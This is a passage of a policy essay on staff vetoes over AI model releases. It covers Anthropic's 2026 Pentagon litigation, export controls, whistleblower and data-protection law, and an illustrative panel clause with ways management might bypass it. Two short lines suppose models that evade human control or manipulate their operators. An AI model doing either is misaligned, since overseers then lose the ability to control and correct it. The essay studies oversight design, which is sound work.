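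The majority also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). This may be weaker evidence than it sounds. Lin's order describes one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

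The two rulings leave Anthropic partly protected. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. But Lin's ruling remained in effect after the appeals decision, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), so the government can't enforce Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with the company.

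Both rulings could still change. Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's decision (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)). The full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

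### Could the same law reach a safety veto?

If the D.C. Circuit's reading survives, the government could try to use it against a safety veto. Suppose a staff committee can withhold every new version of a model until it passes certain tests, which might leave the Pentagon waiting months for an update it needs. An official could argue that the committee can deny the military a working product, and under the majority's reading the committee's good intentions wouldn't matter.

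The argument would be weaker than the one against Anthropic, because the committee would delay the model for everyone rather than restrict what the military did with it. But developers may not want to test this in court. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would face a similar choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". A developer that hopes to sell to the military now has a reason to exempt government customers from any internal veto, or not to create one.

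The government's best argument is that voters can replace a president but not a company's chief executive or its testers. The majority thought the president and the defense secretary should be the ones to weigh the risks of a new technology against the risks of going without it. This is persuasive for deciding which military operations are worth their risks, but less so for judging whether a model works reliably, because the people who built and tested it usually know more about that. The government also didn't need a blacklist to change suppliers, since Anthropic had offered to help it do so.

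### What employees did

Employees at rival companies supported Anthropic in court. In March, a group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief in Washington. In California, 38 people who work on AI argued in another brief that the government's measures would "chill open deliberation" among those who best understand the technology. Lin cited the California brief as evidence that the measures would discourage people from speaking, which was one of three things Anthropic had to prove. But the government hadn't disputed that point, so the brief probably didn't decide the case.

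Anthropic's staff had no visible formal role in the decision. Amodei, the chief executive, negotiated the limits and decided to keep them, and they survived because he was willing to lose the business. Staff would find it much harder to keep such limits if both the government and their chief executive opposed them.

Anthropic could also refuse more easily because the government still wanted its technology. In April 2026, while the two sides were in court, Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, a new Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began using it around that time. A developer whose models were no better than its rivals' would have had less bargaining power.

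### When the government stops a release itself

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after reviewing national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (Moon, 2026) describes this as the government giving Anthropic permission. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on June 9, so the restriction on that model lasted three weeks at most.

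That month, the administration also told OpenAI to restrict the planned release of GPT-5.6, according to Ubergizmo's *The U.S. Government Just Put OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Under Lock And Key* (2026).

The government can therefore do what no internal body is publicly known to have done, but staff can't rely on it to act on their concerns. Officials decide what to review and when to lift a restriction, and they may be worried about foreign hackers when the testers are worried that the model evades human control. Government clearance could also weaken an internal objection. An executive could tell a tester that the Commerce Department had already approved the model, even if the department had never looked at the problem the tester raised.

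### What the law protects

A law can help staff who object by protecting what they say or their jobs, or by giving them a right to decide. The table compares five measures, including Europe's rules on data protection officers, who check how organisations handle personal information.

| Measure | Speech | Job | Decision over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Reports to authorities or inside the company | Ban on retaliation against staff who handle severe risks | None for staff; a penalty if the company breaks its own framework |
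| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) | Reports to authorities or inside the company | Reinstatement and back pay | None |
| EU AI and whistleblower rules | Reports inside the company, to authorities and sometimes to the public | Ban on retaliation | None for staff; the European Commission can act against a model |
| California's 2026 audit bills | Outside assessors' findings | None for staff | None for staff |
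| EU data protection officer | Advice free from the employer's instructions | No dismissal for doing the job | None for the officer; a regulator can ban the data processing |

### SB 53 and the federal whistleblower bill

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious AI incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the law, to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people in the company with the power to investigate. The company may not punish them or use a contract to silence them. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

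Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, and must regularly pass the reports on to officers and directors. This could help a board that otherwise hears about safety only from the chief executive.

SB 53 could protect a tester who warns the attorney general, two days before a launch, that the model can break into hospital networks, but the launch could still go ahead. The danger must also be severe enough, because the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It also doesn't list journalists or independent auditors among the recipients of protected reports, which could matter in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026.

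SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These duties give the state information that staff might otherwise have to leak, but an incident report usually comes too late to stop the decision that caused the incident.

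SB 53 penalizes companies for breaking their published safety frameworks, which could indirectly support an internal veto. If a framework said that no model could launch without the testers' consent, launching one without it would break the law. However, the maximum penalty is only $1 million per violation. The company could also remove the veto by publishing a new framework and its reasons within 30 days, though this would be harder than removing it quietly.

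The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend protection to staff across the country. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties, and it went to a Senate committee. The bill would cover reports of AI security weaknesses and of serious dangers to public safety, even where no other law forbids the conduct. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and later go to court, and could win reinstatement and double back pay. Employers could not use contracts to make staff give up these rights. The bill would protect a tester who objects from retaliation, but it would not stop the company from overriding the objection.

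### European duties

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine developers that don't comply up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue. For a large developer, that is much more than the $1 million fine under SB 53.

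The EU's whistleblower rules have covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026. If an employee reports a violation and then suffers harm at work, the employer has to prove that the two are unconnected. Employees can go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. A report by a tester in Paris could therefore lead the Commission to withdraw a model from Europe, but the decision would be the Commission's.

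### Independent audits

The two California bills on AI auditors and safety assessors, which OpenAI endorsed in September 2026, could make outside checks of models more reliable. A worried tester would have more influence if an independent assessor shared the concern. But neither bill would give staff the right to decide whether a model launches. An audit would work as a veto only if a law or the company's own rules required the assessor's approval before launch. The assessor would then hold the veto, and a developer that could choose and pay its assessor would have a reason to pick a lenient one.

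### The data protection officer

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, including most public bodies and companies whose main business involves monitoring people on a large scale. The officer advises the organisation, checks whether it follows the law and deals with the regulator. The employer must provide the resources the officer needs, and may not tell the officer how to do the job or dismiss or penalise them for doing it. The officer reports directly to top management.

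A head of safety with this protection could give unwelcome advice at less risk than one whom the chief executive can dismiss at will. But managers can legally ignore a data protection officer's advice. An organisation must consult the regulator before processing the data if its own assessment finds a high risk that it can't reduce. The regulator normally has up to eight weeks to reply, or 14 in complex cases, and it can prohibit the processing.

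The courts have enforced the officer's job protection, but slowly. The German company Leistritz dismissed its data protection officer in July 2018, less than six months after appointing her, and said it was outsourcing the work. German law protects these officers more strongly than the GDPR does. An employer usually needs a reason serious enough to justify immediate dismissal, even if the reason has nothing to do with data protection. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in June 2022 that national law may go this far as long as it doesn't protect officers who are unfit for the job. In August 2022, four years after the dismissal, Germany's highest labour court confirmed that it was invalid.

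The courts have also let employers remove officers with conflicting roles. At the chipmaker X-FAB, one employee was both data protection officer and chair of the works council. The company removed him as data protection officer in 2017. In 2023 the same labour court agreed that he could not hold both posts, because he would have had to check how his own council used personal data. An AI developer could face a similar problem if it asked an elected staff representative to act as its independent safety officer.

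Regulators have sometimes fined companies whose officers weren't independent enough. In 2020 Belgium's regulator fined one company €50,000 because its officer also ran the compliance, risk and audit departments. In 2022 Berlin's regulator announced a €525,000 fine against a company whose officer had to check his own decisions, because he also managed two firms that processed data for it. Fines of this size would hardly affect a leading AI developer. It could also release many new models in the four years a court could take to decide whether its safety officer should have kept the job.

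## How could a staff veto be written to resist being bypassed?

A staff veto would be hard to bypass if it applied to every launch regardless of what the company called it, kept the model on hold during a dispute, and could not be changed without an outsider's consent. But no wording can stop a company willing to break the rule openly, so the veto would also depend on enough people being ready to act together against a breach.

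### An illustrative clause

No developer has adopted the design below, and its numbers are invented for illustration. Technical staff elect five colleagues to a panel that reviews each major model. If two of the five object, the model is blocked for up to 30 days while an outside arbiter decides whether to confirm or lift the block.

| Provision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Scope | The panel reviews any model clearly more capable than the last one it reviewed, before outsiders or more than 50 employees can use it, and before it runs as an agent on the company's main systems |
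| Evidence | The company hands over a complete file 14 days ahead. Members see raw test results, use the model and question the testers. Important new evidence adds five working days |
| Trigger | Two members state in writing that a required test or safeguard is missing or has failed, or that they have specific evidence of a severe danger the tests don't cover |
| Ruling | The arbiter rules within 30 days. The company must show that it has dealt with the danger. A confirmed block lasts until it does, with a review every 90 days |
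| Arbiter | The panel and the board agree in advance on three outsiders and pick one by lot for each dispute. If they can't agree, a scientific academy names the three |
| Election | Secret ballot, single three-year terms, and at most two seats up for election each year |
| Removal | Only the arbiter can remove a member, and only for misconduct |
| Budget | The company pays two years' funding in advance into a trust |
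| Job protection | During the term and for two years afterwards, the company needs the arbiter's consent to dismiss, demote or transfer a member |
| Publication | Within a week of each ruling, the arbiter publishes the objection and the result, without details that would help an attacker |
| Amendment | Two-thirds of the stockholders' votes, two-thirds of the technical staff and an outside trust must all agree |

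The company would put the veto clause in its charter and sign a matching contract that lets panel members sue in their own names, a right that the directors of Ben & Jerry's turned out to lack.

Suppose the testers find on Monday that a model due out on Thursday can break into hospital networks. This is new evidence, so the launch has to wait at least five working days. Two panel members object. The company says its filters will stop customers from using this ability, and the arbiter asks an outside tester to attack the filters. If the filters hold, the arbiter lifts the block, perhaps well before the 30 days end. If the tester gets through, the block stays until the company has better filters. The company has to prove that its filters work, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the Challenger launch was unsafe.

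Mistaken blocks would be tolerable. If the members were as accurate as the reviewers in the earlier two-objection example, they would block about 8% of safe models. With each block lasting 30 days, the average delay per safe model would be about two and a half days. A developer with four major releases a year could expect one mistaken block roughly every three years.

A poor arbiter would do more damage. With the same reviewers, the panel alone would let through about 3% of unsafe models. That figure would rise to about 13% if the arbiter lifted 10% of justified blocks, and to about 32% if the arbiter lifted 30%, slightly more than with a single reviewer and no arbiter. Management would gain more from a lenient arbiter than from a lenient panel member, so the two sides choose the arbiters before any dispute begins.

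Using a scientific academy to settle a deadlock has a rough precedent. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the US National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified candidates for the board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons facilities.

### Six ways around the clause

A company that disliked the panel could try to get around the clause without breaking it, most easily by calling a launch a preview, much as Murdoch used "acting" editors. The clause therefore applies based on who can use the model, whatever the company calls the release. It would need an exemption for, say, 200 outside testers who don't pay. A larger preview would have to wait for the panel, even though it might reveal problems that the staff had missed. The company could also split a launch into many small updates. To account for this, the panel compares each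 update with the last model it reviewed, not with the previous update.

A company could get around a veto that covered only releases by keeping the model for internal use. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that developers may increasingly keep their best models to themselves for competitive advantage. The illustrative clause therefore applies to internal use once more than 50 employees have access. It also covers agents, because one engineer could set thousands of them to work. A block would slow the company's own research, including some safety research. A small team of up to 50 could keep working on safeguards, but it could still cause an accident with a very capable model.

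Managers could also give the panel too little time. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company might delay information or bury the important parts in long documents. Under the clause, the 14 days start only when the file is complete, and the file must open with a short list of every failed test. If the panel and management disagree about whether anything is missing, the arbiter decides within two days. These rules can delay launches that nobody objects to by up to two weeks, though the company can use that time for other preparations. Panel members would also need time off from their normal work so that a manager couldn't fill the 14 days with urgent tasks.

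Raising the risk threshold is harder to prevent. Suppose the company's published limit allows a model to break into at most 5% of test networks, and a new model breaks into 8%. Management could raise the limit to 10%. To stop this, the clause could hold each model to the limits in force when its training began, unless three panel members agreed to loosen them. Tighter limits would apply at once. But tests of AI models go out of date quickly, so the company might have to hold back a harmless model because of a limit that most people now think is badly designed.

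Management might try to weaken the panel by transferring a member, moving the testers to a subsidiary whose staff can't vote, or writing new eligibility rules that disqualify current members. The clause would have to give a vote to technical staff at every affiliate that trains or runs the models, and delay new eligibility rules until the next election. Because one dissenter can't block a model, management needs four compliant members out of five. With at most two seats up for election each year, that would take at least two annual elections.

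Management could also try to weaken the panel by driving members out. The runner-up in the last election would normally fill an empty seat, and while the panel had fewer than four members, a single objection would be enough to block, so driving people out would make the panel stricter. The stricter rule would apply even if members resigned for innocent reasons, and the company might be stuck with an obstructive member for three years.

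The last way to bypass the veto is to amend the charter. A merger could have the same effect if the combined company adopted a new charter, so the veto clause has to cover mergers and any sale of the model. It should also exempt models already under review from any amendment. Otherwise, a company with enough votes could repeal the clause to save one valuable launch. These protections would also slow down good-faith corrections and might deter a buyer the company needed.

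### Published proposals

Schuett and colleagues focus most on the reviewers' independence. They argue that removing a member of an ethics board should require a special majority and a special reason, such as a violation of the board's code of conduct, and that a company should never remove someone for the substance of a decision. They also prefer indirect funding. Meta, for example, funds its Oversight Board through a trust, into which it pays several years' money in advance. The board reviews content decisions on Facebook and Instagram and had an annual budget of $20 million.

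One proposal would let a company's directors override an ethics board if they voted to do so by at least as large a majority. If four of five reviewers voted to block a model, six of seven directors would have to vote to release it. Directors who all want a launch could meet even that high threshold in an afternoon, whereas an outside arbiter would be harder to persuade.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) focuses on military and surveillance uses of AI research. It describes a university committee of three researchers, two ethics or policy experts, two community representatives and a lawyer. The committee would have 30 days to decide and would need five of its eight votes to block a use. Researchers could appeal, and the committee would revisit each veto every year.

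Including community representatives partly answers the complaint that nobody elected the experts, but requiring a majority to block a project makes blocking much harder. If all eight members were as accurate as the reviewers in the earlier example, about 19% of unsafe projects would get through, compared with 3% under the two-of-five rule. The committee would almost never block a safe project.

Sahoo and colleagues also offer a simple model of why ethics reviews fail. If *n* people share responsibility and each coordinates with probability α, the enforceable share of responsibility is αⁿ⁻¹/*n*, or about 13% for six people with α at 0.95. They set the share to 100% once someone holds a binding veto. This assumes that nobody can get around the veto, and ensuring that is the hardest part of the problem.

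Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal would work much faster. Any member of the technical staff could order an immediate halt to a training run, and a designated colleague would have to carry it out. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff member might have to justify the halt within an hour, and the project's board might take over within several more hours. A supermajority of the board would also have to approve each major step from the start of training to internal use.

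This covers training, which the illustrative clause leaves out, but Hastings-Woodhouse imagines a single AI project run by the US government, with a board whose authority comes from Congress. A private developer could copy the short halt but would still have rivals and investors to worry about. Hastings-Woodhouse also notes that someone might use the power for sabotage, and suggests pause requests with a quick review as a safer alternative. Requiring more senior approval for longer pauses is a sensible compromise, because one person could then halt work in an emergency but not hold up the project for a month.

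Stix and colleagues give staff a smaller role. An internal team would test a model before employees could use it, and a separate oversight board would decide whether to allow internal use, by whom and for what. They prefer outsiders for this board because employees have more conflicts of interest. They acknowledge that the board's value depends on who can disband or overrule it, and cite what happened to OpenAI's board.

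Their most useful addition is monitoring after approval. The oversight board could check usage logs, review who has access and receive automatic warnings about unusual activity. The illustrative clause would need similar monitoring, because otherwise the panel would not know when the 51st employee logged in.

### Why some rules last

Seventeenth-century England is a famous case of a powerful ruler accepting limits that lasted. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, use it to explain credible commitment, making a promise that others can expect you to keep even when you would rather break it.

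English kings had a poor record of repaying lenders. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 for one year at 10% interest. He paid the first year's interest and then refused to repay the loan. His son Charles I cut the rate to 8%, and the lenders waited until 1628 for their money. A king who hopes to borrow again has a reason to protect his reputation, but North and Weingast argue that this stops restraining him when his survival is at stake, because he then cares much less about the future.

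Suppose, using invented numbers, that breaking a promise gains a ruler 10 today but loses him 1 every year from next year onwards. If he values each year at 95% of the year before, the future losses add up to 19 in today's terms, so he keeps the promise. If a war makes him value each year at only 80% of the year before, they add up to 4, so he breaks it. An AI developer that fears a rival will overtake it within months may think the same way.

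After James II lost the throne to William and Mary in the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change taxes or the terms of its loans. The king was also kept from bypassing Parliament, because he could no longer make law alone, live on money that Parliament didn't control, or dismiss judges who ruled against him.

Parliament had good reason to be thorough, because a few years earlier the Crown had rewritten the charters of many of the towns that elected MPs. Those towns then returned 104 members, only one of them from the Whigs, the main opposition party. The king had kept Parliament but changed who sat in it, much as a company might keep a safety panel but change its members.

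North and Weingast give two reasons why the settlement held. Opponents had already removed two kings, so the threat to remove another was believable. In return for accepting the settlement, the king also got enough tax revenue from Parliament to fight a major war against France. Lenders came to trust the government far more, and its debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697.

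Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that a leader whom nobody can judge will attract only limited support, because supporters can't rely on his promises, and that he can attract more by creating a court that could remove him. A staff veto might similarly help a developer attract cautious researchers, who might prefer an employer they could stop. The benefit may be small with investors, though, since Anthropic raised enormous sums without giving its staff a veto.

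### Who would act on a breach?

If the company launched a blocked model anyway, the panel could go to court, but customers might be using the model before a judge ruled. The contract could require the company to give away all revenue it earned from the model until the arbiter lifted the block. That would remove much of the reason to launch early, although US courts sometimes refuse to enforce a payment that looks like a punishment rather than a fair estimate of the loss.

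The company's leaders would have more to fear from bypassing a veto if employees, directors and customers all reacted at once. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem. Limits on officials last only if respecting them is in the officials' own interest, which depends on whether citizens will act together. *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (Weingast, 2005) starts with a society of one sovereign and two citizens.

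An AI developer could face the same problem. Suppose the engineers and the outside directors can reverse an illegal launch only if both groups resist. Each group gains 2 if they succeed together and loses 2 if it resists alone. Resisting is worthwhile for a group only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to join. Both groups may therefore do nothing even if they want to reverse the launch. Management could make inaction more likely by paying the engineers a large launch bonus.

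A clear rule helps people predict how others will react if it is broken. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) argue that ordinary people can enforce rules by withdrawing cooperation or damaging an offender's reputation, but only if they share a view of what deserves punishment. They argue that this requires an institution that can settle what counts as a violation, with rules that are clear, open and stable. "No outsider may use a blocked model" would work better than "the company will release models responsibly", because two engineers who have never met would agree on whether the company had broken the first rule.

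The arbiter should publish every ruling, and the panel should tell all staff as soon as it blocks a model, because people are more likely to act if they know everyone else has heard the same news. The outside trust could go further and promise in advance to seek the removal of any director who votes to ignore a block.

Keeping the veto narrow should also help. Weingast writes that "all successful constitutions lower the stakes of politics" (quoted by Econlib). Management has less reason to fight a 30-day delay that an outsider can end than a permanent ban that five employees control. The veto is weakest when a block is confirmed and there is no obvious fix, because the block could then last for months and put the whole company at risk.

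### How hard should the clause be to change?

Entrenching a veto also makes its flaws harder to fix. Thirty days might prove too short to test a new kind of model. The panel might hold up an urgent security fix, or members might use their objections to bargain over pay. If AI agents took over most research and only ten technical staff remained, half of them would sit on the panel. In any of these cases, a clause that nobody could change would be a serious problem.

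One solution is to make only the essentials very hard to remove: staff elections, the two-objection rule, the wait during a dispute and the outside arbiter. To keep management from weakening the panel through smaller changes, the board could change details such as the 14-day review or the 50-person limit only if a majority of the panel (three members) agreed.

Another option is to make the clause easier to repeal at first. For the first three years, repeal might require only two-thirds of the stockholders' votes and the outside trust's consent. After that, it would also require the staff's consent. The threshold for abolishing Anthropic's trust similarly rose over time. Having the clause expire automatically would be a mistake, because management could wait for it to lapse. It would be safer to require a public review and keep the clause in force unless everyone whose consent was needed agreed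 to change it.

The outside arbiter also makes entrenchment less risky, because the company can get a mistaken block lifted without changing the rule. North and Weingast similarly explain why Parliament didn't abuse the powers it had taken from the king. It could approve spending only for purposes the Crown had proposed, and independent courts limited both Parliament and the Crown. The panel would have even less power than Parliament, since it could delay a model but couldn't launch one, spend the company's money or keep a block in place by itself.

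These safeguards seem strong enough to justify entrenching the essentials. At the earlier figure of $20 million a day, a mistaken 30-day block would cost $600 million, which a leading developer could survive. Losing the veto just before a catastrophic release could do far more harm. Still, Weingast notes that constitutions often come out of crises, and a developer is probably most likely to accept a clause like this soon after a frightening accident. Rules written in those conditions will include some mistakes, which is a good reason to begin with a trial period.
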